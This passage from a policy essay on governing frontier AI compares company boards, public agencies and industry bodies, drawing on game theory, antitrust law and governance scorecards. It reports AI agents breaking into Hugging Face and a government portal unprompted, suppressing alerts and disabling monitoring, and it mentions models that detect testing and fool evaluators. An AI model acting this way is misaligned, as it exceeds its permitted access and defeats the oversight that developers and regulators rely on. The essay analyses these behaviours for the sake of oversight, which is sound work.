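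A criminal case would be harder because federal hacking offences generally require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. An employee who ordered the same agents to break in would face much greater legal risk than one who failed to stop them.

Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows the largest fines, up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of 20 billion euros, the maximum would be 600 million. The European Commission can fine a developer for refusing it access to a model, among other grounds. Before imposing any fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear its reply.

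The European Commission's power to impose fines under Article 101 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. No such fine had become public by October.

Proposals for tighter oversight in Australia include a new regulator, but it would need a statute before it could demand a developer's records. For now, California is using the break-in at an Australian government portal as evidence in a San Francisco court, which it can do because OpenAI is based in the state. A government whose systems are attacked by a foreign company's agents may have to rely on the company's home state to act.

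### What the state did and what it borrowed

| Task | Who did it after the Hugging Face attack | What they needed from others |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the intrusion | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI needed Hugging Face's findings to make the connection |
| Containing the agents | OpenAI | Little for its own systems, but Hugging Face had to secure its own |
| Reconstructing events | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Each needed the other's evidence |
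| Explaining the agents' behaviour | OpenAI, METR and Redwood | The outside researchers needed OpenAI's records and permission |
| Compelling answers | State attorneys general | OpenAI's records, and people able to interpret them |
| Seeking penalties and binding changes | California | Evidence from OpenAI, and a judge's agreement |

Only public agencies used legal compulsion, and only a court can now impose penalties on OpenAI or make its promised changes binding. Hugging Face could have sued for its own losses, but it had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI. OpenAI (2026) presented the two companies as partners in dealing with the incident in its first announcement. A state can act without waiting for the victim, and can seek protection for people the agents have not yet harmed.

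But the attorney general did not discover or reconstruct the attack. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, and no outsider has publicly confirmed it. Even a government with much stronger powers would depend on the records a developer's systems kept. If agents can suppress alerts or disable monitoring, as OpenAI reported in October, some of the records it needs may never exist.

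## Restraint when competitors may not follow

When OpenAI patched the flaws that had let its agents reach the internet, it made other companies safer, whatever Google or Anthropic did. But holding back a more capable model protects the public only if enough other developers do the same, so no company's board can achieve this alone. Suppose OpenAI delays a model that could help criminals break into hospitals, and a rival releases an equally capable one a week later. The hospitals are hardly any safer, and OpenAI has lost customers.

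Most of the pauses that developers made alone in 2026 gave them time to repair their own systems. Restraint is easier in that case, so these pauses are weak evidence that a company would give up months of progress while its rivals carried on.

### Two developers and four outcomes

A simple game shows how restraint can fail even when every developer would benefit from it. Two developers, A and B, can each either race or hold back, which means delaying more capable models until safety work catches up. In the illustrative payoffs below, the first number in each cell is A's, the second is B's, and higher is better.

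| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore A's best reply to either choice, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

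The result depends on how much each developer values each outcome. If each feared an accident so much that racing alone was worth only 2 to it, holding back would be the best reply to a rival that held back, and the two would mainly need to trust each other. Public warnings about AI can help if they convince developers that winning is worth less than they thought.

The payoffs also include only the effects on the two developers. If a race leads to attacks on hospitals, the outcome in which both developers race is much worse for society than you would conclude from their payoffs of 1 each.

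### What a penalty or an inspection changes

If a regulator imposes a penalty of 1.5 on any developer that races, racing alone is worth 2.5, less than the 3 from holding back. Racing against a rival that also races is worth minus 0.5, less than the 0 from holding back. Holding back is then the best choice whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, and no developer has to pay it if it works.

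The penalty has to be larger if the regulator misses some cases. A regulator that catches one racing developer in four needs a penalty above 4. A company might accept even the largest EU fine if it expected to earn more by being first. The European Commission's power to take a model off the market is probably a stronger deterrent.

Developers could also make conditional promises, in which each agrees to hold back as long as it can verify that the other is doing so. Suppose A and B make such promises for a year, but B secretly races. A discovers this after three months and starts racing too. B then averages 1.75 over the year (4 for three months and 1 for nine), less than the 3 it would have had by keeping its promise. B gains from cheating only if A takes more than eight months to discover it.

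This calculation assumes that B's secret lead disappears once A joins the race. If B has used those three months to build a model that speeds up its own research, the lead may last, and A would need to discover the cheating much sooner. A conditional promise is still far safer than an unconditional one. If B openly refuses to hold back, A can race and get 1, as it would have without the promise, while a developer that has promised to hold back regardless gets 0.

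### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic once came close to committing to unconditional restraint. Until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause if it could not make a dangerous model safe enough, although it could relax its safeguards if a rival was about to build an equally dangerous model without them. The February rewrite removed the commitment to pause, and Anthropic would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

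The company's stated reason was that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe. Developers with the weakest safeguards would then set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most capable models.

The game supports part of this argument, since a developer that holds back alone gets the worst payoff. But any developer, including a careless one, can use the same reasoning to justify carrying on. Anthropic's promise also applies only when it is well ahead, so it doesn't apply in a close race, when developers have the most reason to cut corners. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

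*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes another answer to racing, Anthropic's "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. In the game, rewarding restraint by more than 1 would work as well as penalizing racing by the same amount.

Amodei gives recruitment as an example of such a reward. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He claims that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates mention it. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this method but objects to the wider strategy, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages others to race as well.

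The method also works better for practices that rivals can copy at little cost, such as a whistleblowing policy. Delaying a model by six months is much more expensive, and few customers will choose a developer for doing so.

### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

By September 2026 Amodei had concluded that developers had to slow the growth of their models' capabilities as well as invest in safety. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He warned that within six to twelve months, more capable agents behaving the same way could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Slowing down might give safety research "an extra year or two".

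His proposal has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with other countries, including China.

The order makes sense in this game because developers can make conditional promises only once they can check each other. Amodei accepts that promises will not be enough. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*, he calls regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate.

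OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators too is some evidence that developers will match each other. But the agreements it signed in November were narrower, and letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than delaying its best model.

Critics may suspect that Amodei wants to stop the AI race because his company is winning it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI, preparing to go public, and telling investors about a possible $30 trillion market. He argues that the industry cannot be trusted to restrain itself even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

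The American Conservative goes further and predicts a cartel, arguing that established companies could afford to comply with new rules while newcomers could not. Whether that happens depends on how legislators write the rules. California's SB 53 already reserves its heaviest duties for developers with large revenues, and a limit on the pace of development could similarly exempt smaller companies until they approached the frontier. The magazine also objects that one of METR's funders has personal ties to Anthropic's leaders. Those ties are a good reason to use several evaluators, but they do not show that slowing down is a bad idea.

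A fairer test of Amodei's motives is what Anthropic gives up. The company waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, far less than the 60 to 90 days he recommends. There may be practical reasons to start with a short wait, but the gap is also what one would expect from the game. Anthropic can bear a 14-day wait alone, but a three-month wait would be much easier if every company had to do it.

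### The planned Standards Authority

The companies' joint plan began before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, cites a CNN report that traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed an American-led body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokerage firms. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

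Most of the details come from anonymous sources who spoke to The Information. The companies tentatively called the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By 4 December they had not announced a launch or named any members besides themselves, so Meta and xAI might remain outside.

According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* (2026), the authority would support outside organisations that test models before release and write guidelines for reporting incidents. It would also define what companies' voluntary safety commitments mean in practice and set qualifications for auditors. The working group disagreed about whether the authority should run its own tests. Some members wanted it to because they thought the US government's testing centre had too few resources.

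The shortlists suggest that the companies want a body with political weight. Asianet Newsable reports that they considered former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as chair, and former advisers to both the Trump and Biden administrations as chief executive. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, was a possible scientific adviser. Her expertise would be valuable, but METR is an evaluator, so she could end up advising the body that decides who is qualified to do METR's work.

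The companies have not explained how they would pay for the authority or how it could punish members that break its rules. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests a common fund for assessors, much like the one Rosenbacke and colleagues propose for supervisors. Sanctions are a harder problem, because in the game a body that can only publish standards changes no payoffs unless customers, insurers or courts punish companies that ignore the standards.

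### FINRA without the SEC

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for its members. It is private and funded mostly by the firms it regulates, so industry funding alone does not make such a body useless. Its strength comes largely from federal law and from supervision by a public agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

| | FINRA | Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned |
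|---|---|---|
| Who belongs? | Nearly every American firm that sells securities to the public has to join | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, by choice |
| Who pays? | Mostly its members, through fees | Not disclosed |
| What does it check? | Members' records and their treatment of customers | Outside organisations would test models. Its own role is undecided |
| What can it impose? | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not disclosed |
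| Who supervises it? | The SEC approves most of its rules, hears appeals and can remove its officers | No public agency |

A firm expelled from FINRA loses most of its business because it can no longer sell securities to the public, so expulsion works like a very large penalty in the game. But a developer expelled from the Standards Authority would keep its customers and might gain an advantage, since it would no longer have to follow rules that its competitors still obeyed.

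The SEC also protects outsiders from FINRA's members, because it can reject a rule that benefits brokers at their customers' expense. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set a weak testing standard, or one that only companies of their size could meet, nobody would have the authority to change it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) similarly argues that bank monitors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties.

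The companies originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to Stan (2026) in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. Asianet Newsable reports that the White House had told them to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. An industry body could therefore be a step towards a supervised one, which some company representatives still hope for.

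The American nuclear industry is an encouraging precedent. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants. They understood that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers have a similar reason to worry about each other's agents. But the nuclear companies also had a federal regulator that could close a plant, so safety never depended on the institute alone.

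### Why rivals cannot simply agree to slow down

Even developers that trust each other could break the law by agreeing to slow down. American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agree to delay their products, customers have less to choose from, as they do under an ordinary cartel.

Good intentions are not much of a defence in antitrust law. An American association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that price competition would lead to cheap, unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, and a private association could not overrule that decision on the grounds that competition was dangerous. Developers that agreed with each other to delay their models for safety would face much the same objection.

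European law creates a similar risk. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of 875 million euros for colluding with Daimler over technology that cleans diesel exhaust. The three had developed systems that could clean exhaust better than the law required, but agreed not to compete by doing so. Their agreement left people breathing dirtier air, which shows why regulators distrust agreements to limit technical progress.

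Other kinds of cooperation are legally much safer. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common technical standard against any harm to competition, so developers can probably agree on how to test a model for cyber capabilities. They can also campaign together for a law that would slow them all down. Coordinating on how fast each company develops its models and when it releases them carries the most legal risk, but it also matters most for restraint. The reported tasks of the Standards Authority are among the safer kinds of cooperation. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need the government's support.

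Supervision by an agency can provide that support. In 1963 the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against the New York Stock Exchange, which had made its members cut their private telephone lines to a Texas broker without telling him why. One reason was that the SEC had no power to review the decision. In 1975 the Court protected the exchange's fixed commissions from antitrust law because the SEC supervised them. By doing without an agency, the Standards Authority loses a possible legal defence as well as a source of penalties. Congress could solve this by exempting developers' supervised safety agreements from antitrust law.

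### The White House Accord and Congress

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 covers more companies than the planned authority. Trump signed it with the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers of control:

- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from hacking into other systems;
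- an internal team that checks whether the controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

These are sensible precautions for making one's own model safe, but none of them limits how fast a company may develop AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

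The audits might still have helped developers check each other, but each company picks its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Anthropic could not learn much about OpenAI's restraint from an audit that used different tests and went only to OpenAI's board. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to set standards and, according to CNA, promised to have minimum standards for their own controls by 31 January 2027. The accord also allows that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

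Rubio-Licht describes the FRONTIER Act, one of several proposals before Congress, which would require frontier developers to admit embedded evaluators. The House bill has support from both parties and from OpenAI, and it would extend verification to American developers that have not volunteered. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators cannot change a company's behaviour on their own. Someone must also have the power to make the company fix what they find.

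In November, Amodei (2026) set out his principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. As thezvi explains, Amodei presents five elements as the minimum for an effective law and opposes a broad ban on state AI laws. A weak federal law that replaced California's and New York's could leave developers with fewer duties than they have now.

The White House (2026) has proposed a national policy framework for AI, but Congress has not enacted it. Legislators have also had to work without the administration's separate framework for testing frontier models. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) from ARI, an American campaign group, urged the White House to publish the testing framework so that Congress could use it in writing a law. The request was reasonable, because Congress can hardly decide whether to make a testing scheme compulsory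 without knowing what it involves.

### Beijing and the G20

A U.S. federal law would not cover Chinese developers, so the United States would need some understanding with China to restrain all the main competitors. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which China calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

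An incident channel between the United States and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese government system, American officials could use the channel to explain that nobody had ordered an attack. But the channel would not let either country check what the other was training, so neither could use it to make a promise to slow down if the other did.

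The US and Chinese governments have also been hostile to a slowdown. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto quotes Trump's reply to Amodei that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal for restraint an attempt to hold back China's AI development and protect American dominance. It had some reason to think so, since Amodei had also called for tighter limits on the chips China can buy.

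Britain holds the 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes both the United States and China. The National reports that Britain wants to use the presidency to form a regulatory "coalition of the willing". Burnham was due to present his ideas at a G20 meeting in Florida in December. According to the Cyprus Mail, he wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, has called for more international cooperation on testing new models.

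The G20 works by consensus and cannot bind its members, so Britain would probably have to start with a smaller group. The Paris call of November 2026 roughly followed this pattern. BetaKit reports that its signatories agreed to common technical standards and remain open to newcomers. But the call lacks the two governments and several of the companies that matter most to a race. A coalition of willing countries has the same weakness unless it can put pressure on those that refuse to join.

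### Would national rules only move the race abroad?

Opponents argue that national limits would hand the lead to another country without making anyone safer. If American developers waited a year, Chinese developers could overtake them, and the most dangerous models would then come from companies that American officials could not inspect. Developers might also leave for a country with looser rules.

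A frontier developer would find it hard to move abroad. Its data centres take years to build and need enormous amounts of power, its researchers have homes and families, and American export controls restrict where it can take its chips. Losing the lead is a more serious concern, especially if the lead is small. Alberto believes that Anthropic and OpenAI are far enough ahead to slow down without China passing them. But a lead can shrink quickly if rivals train their models on answers from the leader's models, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows exactly what they have built.

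Amodei would protect the American lead with chip controls and measures against copying. These would make it safer for American developers to slow down first, but they could make an agreement with China harder to reach, because China has little reason to join a scheme that keeps it in second place. The United States might have to offer China more chips in return for verified restraint, which is the opposite of what Amodei proposes.

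One reply to the opponents is that a country can regulate foreign developers that want to sell there, as the EU does through its AI Act. In the game, losing European customers would be an effective penalty for racing if it cost the developer more than 1. The penalty would grow if Britain's coalition brought together enough countries with common rules, even without the United States or China, because their combined market would be worth more.

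The threat of losing market access has less influence over a developer that does not need foreign customers. Such a developer could use its best model only for its own research, publish the weights for anyone to download, or work mainly for its own country's army. The threat also has to be believable, but a government that banned the best model would deprive its own hospitals and businesses of it, and they would complain.

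Mutual inspection could cover some of these cases. Rubio-Licht reports that Elon Musk wants the leading American developers and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" to test each other's models before release. Competitors would know what faults to look for and have a strong incentive to find them. But they might also learn each other's secrets, or exaggerate a fault to delay a rival's launch, so neutral inspectors would be better. Testing before release would also miss models that a company never intended to release.

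Governments have accepted much more intrusive inspection of weapons. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors lived outside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for years and checked what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Inspectors could do something similar at large data centres, which are hard to hide because they use so much power. But their use would be harder to identify than a missile, because a data centre training a dangerous model can look much the same from outside as one answering customers' questions. Inspectors would have to go inside and see records that both companies and governments consider secret.

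## Judging which structure does better

Public agencies can force rival developers to hold back, which no company board can do, but managers can usually halt a training run faster than an agency could. Comparing such strengths may not settle which structure is better overall. In comparative law, Michaels doubts that the functional method can support a similar verdict, though some comparative lawyers have used it to call whichever law performs its function best the "better law".

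### Why equivalence cannot produce a ranking

"Equivalent" literally means "of equal value". Michaels argues that if a comparatist calls two institutions equivalent because both respond to the same problem, that shared response cannot also show that one is better. A ranking needs a difference, and the comparatist has deliberately picked the respect in which the two are alike. Michaels suggests this may be why so many comparative studies list similarities and differences but then have no criteria for choosing between institutions.

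The yardstick therefore has to be each institution's costs or its effects on other problems. Michaels gives the example of car accidents. New Zealand compensates injured people through an insurance scheme, while English law relies on victims suing whoever hurt them. New Zealand's scheme arguably compensates people better because its transaction costs are lower, while English law arguably deters better because it gives people more reason to drive carefully. But New Zealand may deter careless drivers through criminal law instead, so a fair comparison has to include that and the cost of the extra criminal trials, and it ends up covering both legal systems as a whole.

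According to Ball, victims receive only about half of the compensation paid in American tort cases, and lawyers' fees and administration take much of the rest. A federal scheme for vaccine injuries delivers an estimated 85 per cent to victims. That is a good reason to prefer such a scheme for compensation, but it doesn't show which system makes manufacturers more careful.

The argument about equivalence has a weak point, because two institutions can respond to the same problem and one can still do it better. If boards caught half of all dangerous models before release and agencies caught nine-tenths, nobody would call them equal. Michaels allows that one institution may be better "regarding a certain function", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that equivalents have equal value by definition.

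Nobody knows how often each governance structure would catch a dangerous frontier AI release. There have been few such releases, and developers may keep near misses to themselves. Any ranking therefore has to rely largely on judgements about how institutions work and what matters most. Michaels calls this a policy decision, so comparing the structures can inform it but not settle it.

### Six arrangements on six criteria

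Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes the yardstick from political theory. The study, published in April, uses six criteria:

- Legitimacy: the people bound by a decision get reasons they could reasonably accept.
- Accountability: an independent body gets information, can demand an explanation and can impose consequences.
- Corrigibility: someone outside can correct, restrict or halt the AI system.
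- Non-domination: the people affected can challenge decisions in practice.
- Subsidiarity: decisions rest at the lowest level that can make them effectively.
- Institutional resilience: the arrangement keeps working when part of it fails.

Rost rated six arrangements as strong, adequate, strained or failing on each of these criteria, for a total of 36 ratings. Three are the EU AI Act, the UK AI Security Institute and the voluntary commitments of frontier developers. The other three are the software that some American courts use in sentencing, the regulation of AI medical devices by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and international nuclear inspections, which people often propose as a model for AI.

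| Criterion | FDA | EU AI Act | UK institute | Voluntary commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Accountability | Strong | Strained | Adequate | Failing |
| Corrigibility | Strong | Adequate | Failing | Strained |
| Non-domination | Adequate | Strained | Strained | Failing |
| Subsidiarity | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate | Strained |
| Institutional resilience | Strained | Adequate | Strained | Failing |

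The EU AI Act has the strongest democratic backing of the six, but unelected standards bodies translate its requirements, such as fairness, into technical specifications. Rost also marked it down because many companies assess their own systems. The UK institute did well on accountability because it publishes its evaluations and testing software, but it cannot block a release. Voluntary commitments fail on four criteria because developers define the risks, run the tests and interpret the results themselves.

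The main finding is that secrecy becomes a different kind of problem as AI systems become more capable than their overseers. The sentencing software is a trade secret, so a court could solve the problem by ordering disclosure, but that would not work for a frontier model that behaves differently when it is being tested.

Rost also finds that legitimacy and non-domination are under strain more often than corrigibility and resilience. The proposed explanation is plausible: a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a model, but people cannot usefully contest a decision they cannot follow. However, the finding rests on small differences among only six arrangements. Legitimacy is strained or failing in four and non-domination in five, compared with three each for corrigibility and resilience.

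Rost acknowledges the study's limits. One person developed the criteria and made all the ratings. The most capable AI systems also have some of the weakest institutions, so the sample cannot show whether capability or poor design causes the strain. Much of the apparent trend depends on voluntary commitments, and Rost accepts that the remaining cases would not support it.

Another rater could also reasonably have swapped the corrigibility ratings for the UK institute and a developer's own commitments. Rost's definition of "strained" includes correction through voluntary compliance, which is how the institute gets results. "Failing" means that no outside mechanism exists, which is closer to a developer's own commitments. The two are also parts of one arrangement, in which the institute finds a flaw and the developer fixes it, so scoring them separately marks each down for lacking what the other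 supplies.

The EU AI Act rates higher than voluntary commitments on all six criteria, so it ranks above them under any weighting. But the criteria leave out speed and technical expertise, and a company might do better on both. The order of the EU AI Act and the UK institute depends on the weighting, since someone who cared mainly about accountability would put the institute first.

The sample contains no multi-stakeholder body. Much of the evidence on the EU AI Act also concerns national authorities and uses such as facial recognition. Governments had been slow to appoint many of those authorities. The AI Office, which supervises frontier models, gained its main enforcement powers four months after the study appeared.

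### Why other scores disagree

Rost gives the developers a single rating of "failing", but they differ widely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies, and their scores for involving external auditors range from 0 to 90%. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, gets the top score for involving auditors but 0 for oversight. Half of the twelve companies get 0 for oversight and the best gets 50%, so the two studies agree that corporate oversight is weak.

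Studies of countries differ in how much credit they give for having a law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts national regulation into four tiers and reserves the top three for countries with dedicated AI legislation or rules. A country that relied entirely on voluntary testing would be in the lowest tier, however good its tests were. A separate part of the assessment does give credit for having a safety institute.

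*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions on 25 criteria. It assesses each country's whole collection of laws, guidance and institutions rather than its most prominent law, because a binding rule may achieve little until an institution has the authority to apply it, and a voluntary framework can change what companies do. The study includes the caveat that its results do not prove that anyone is safer.

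How a study defines a structure can also decide how well it scores. *Beyond Training* (2026), which examines ways of governing AI models while they are in use, never rates industry self-regulation as a primary means of control, because it binds only the companies that join. But the study's definition of self-regulation excludes industry groups that set up accredited laboratories or independent auditors, and the study acknowledges that these could score higher. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which may set qualifications for auditors, could count either as self-regulation or as one of the excluded groups.

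Scorecards also tend to favour what their authors recommend. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) scores ten instruments, from the EU AI Act to a Microsoft toolkit, and argues for independent certification. Its eight dimensions draw partly on the vocabulary of certification, which puts other instruments at a disadvantage. Wang rates developers "strong" on one of six criteria, seeing frontier risks early, and rates the organisations that use AI "strong" on the other five. One of those five is whether controls work across products from several suppliers, which matters much more to a bank's IT department than to someone worried about a pandemic.

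None of these scales was built to compare boards, agencies and multi-stakeholder bodies. The most useful tool for assessing multi-stakeholder bodies may be the coding form in *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), which compares the EU, the United States, China and an engineering association. The form has one entry for whether a group has a formal role and another for how much influence it has, scored from 1 to 5. Companies and campaigners who could only comment on the EU's Code of Practice would have a formal role but might score low on influence.

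### How much three checks are worth

Ranking the structures assumes that a society has to choose between them. Some checks are substitutes, meaning that one makes another less useful, and two bodies that read the same developer's report are nearly so. Other checks are complements, meaning that each makes the other more useful. For example, METR can find a danger but cannot order a halt, and its findings could give the European Commission the evidence it needs to justify restricting a model.

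*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that in security "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". As a rough illustration of that worth, suppose a board, an agency and an outside evaluator check every release, and any of them can stop it. Each misses 20 per cent of the dangerous releases. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss 0.8 per cent of the dangerous ones (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2).

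Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from the same faulty evidence, which the developer gave to all three. All three checks then miss the danger in 10 per cent of dangerous releases. In the other 90 per cent, each check misses one case in nine, which keeps its overall miss rate at 20 per cent. All three miss about another 0.1 per cent of dangerous releases by coincidence, so about 10 per cent get past every check.

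| Checks | Dangerous releases that get through |
|---|---|
| One check | 20% |
| Three independent checks | 0.8% |
| Three checks that share faulty evidence | 10.1% |
| Four checks that share faulty evidence | 10.0% |
| Three checks, one of which gathers its own evidence | 2.2% |

A fourth check that relies on the same evidence adds almost nothing here, but letting one of the original three gather its own evidence removes more than three-quarters of the remaining misses. On these figures, giving an existing evaluator better access to a developer's systems would help far more than creating another committee to read the developer's reports.

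Evidence from separate sources may still share a weakness. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about technical safeguards, which can fail together if they have the same failure modes. Similarly, a model that can tell when it is being tested could fool both an agency and an outside evaluator, even if each designed its own test.

Extra checks also block more safe releases by mistake. If each of three independent checks wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe releases, together they block about 14 per cent. A blocked release could, for example, leave a hospital waiting longer for a better diagnostic model.

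The calculation assumes that every check can stop a release. If only the board can stop one, the agency and the evaluator help only when the directors listen to them.

### What each structure gives up

| | Company board | Public agency | Multi-stakeholder body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Management can act within hours, but directors may hear late | From 90 minutes for the US export order to probably months in the EU | Slow. The EU code took eight months from first draft to final text |
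| Expertise | The developer's own researchers, if managers pass on what they know | Varies with pay and budget | Wide, but mostly part-time and with less inside knowledge |
| Independence | Little from the company's commercial interests | From developers, but not from the government's own aims | Depends on who pays and who appoints |
| Public consent | None | Strong where a legislature has acted, weaker where ministers acted alone | Some, though nobody elects the participants |
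| Reach | One company, wherever it operates | Every developer the law covers, but mainly in one territory | Across borders, but only those who join |

Many of these weaknesses are hard to remove without losing a strength. A company's board can act quickly partly because it does not have to consult the public. A multi-stakeholder body may attract companies from many countries because it cannot force them to do anything, and giving it the power to fine members could drive some away.

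Expertise and independence are especially hard to combine. The people who best understand frontier models have often worked for a developer and may own its shares. An agency that refused to hire them would be more independent but worse at its job. An agency that hired them could require them to sell their shares, but it would find it harder to remove the influence of their friendships and career hopes.

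### The case for private governance

Under Ball's proposal, a government commission would license several private regulators, which would compete for developers' business. Each would set safety standards and audit its clients every year. A certified developer would be protected from tort lawsuits over other people's misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It could still be sued if its own model escaped during internal use and harmed someone, so the protection would not cover an incident like the break-in at Hugging Face.

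His main political argument is that a single government regulator would attract lobbying from everyone whose work AI threatens. Doctors, lawyers and media companies might press the regulator to slow AI down, for example by requiring a licensed professional to review a model's output. He accepts that these groups have a right to defend their interests, but thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

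Ball also doubts that agencies can keep up. Overseeing AI will probably require using it, and governments are usually slow to adopt new technology. He says the bureau that enforces American export controls on AI chips is short of funds and relies on outdated computer systems, even though both parties have supported it. Developers might also share sensitive information more freely with a neutral private body than with an agency that could use it against them.

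To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient regulator, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would end legal protection for all of that regulator's clients. This would give careful developers a reason to avoid regulators known for being lax.

This safeguard is also the proposal's weakest point. There are only a few frontier developers. If three of the largest used the same regulator, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong. The commission might hesitate to revoke it, and the regulator would know that. To recognise negligence, the commission would also need some of the expertise, money and resistance to lobbying that Ball doubts governments have.

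His best answer is that the commission would have less to do than an ordinary regulator, because it would audit a few private bodies instead of every model. He also concedes that the British and American testing institutes have hired able people, and that private regulators would struggle to recruit experts without ties to the industry.

California will soon test part of the idea with a law on independent verifiers, which takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The law does not include the legal protection that Ball proposes as the main incentive for developers to take part, so it may show how much they will pay for a better reputation alone. If few hire a verifier, that would not refute his proposal.

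### The case for public authority

The strongest argument for public authority is about domination, and it holds even if governments are no better at safety. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are dominated when someone can interfere in their lives and they have no control over it. On this view, a developer that can release a dangerous model without answering to anyone dominates the public even if it always chooses well. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in May 2025, critics thought it had weakened several commitments, but no outside body could make the company justify the change.

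A law also applies to companies that would never volunteer. Under Ball's scheme, a developer that declined certification would face only the ordinary risk of being sued, which may not deter a company that could cause more damage than it could pay for.

Defenders of public authority can point to the FDA when critics call regulation too slow. By early 2025 the agency had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. A manufacturer can agree with the FDA in advance on a range of changes to a device, then make them without a new authorisation. Rost suggests that rules for frontier AI could work similarly, with an outside review whenever a developer wanted to go beyond the agreed range.

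The precedent is encouraging but limited. About three-quarters of those devices are for radiology, and most do one narrow task that a reviewer can check, whereas a frontier model can do thousands of things, some of which nobody has thought to test. The FDA had not authorised any generative AI device, and it had lost about 15 per cent of its staff.

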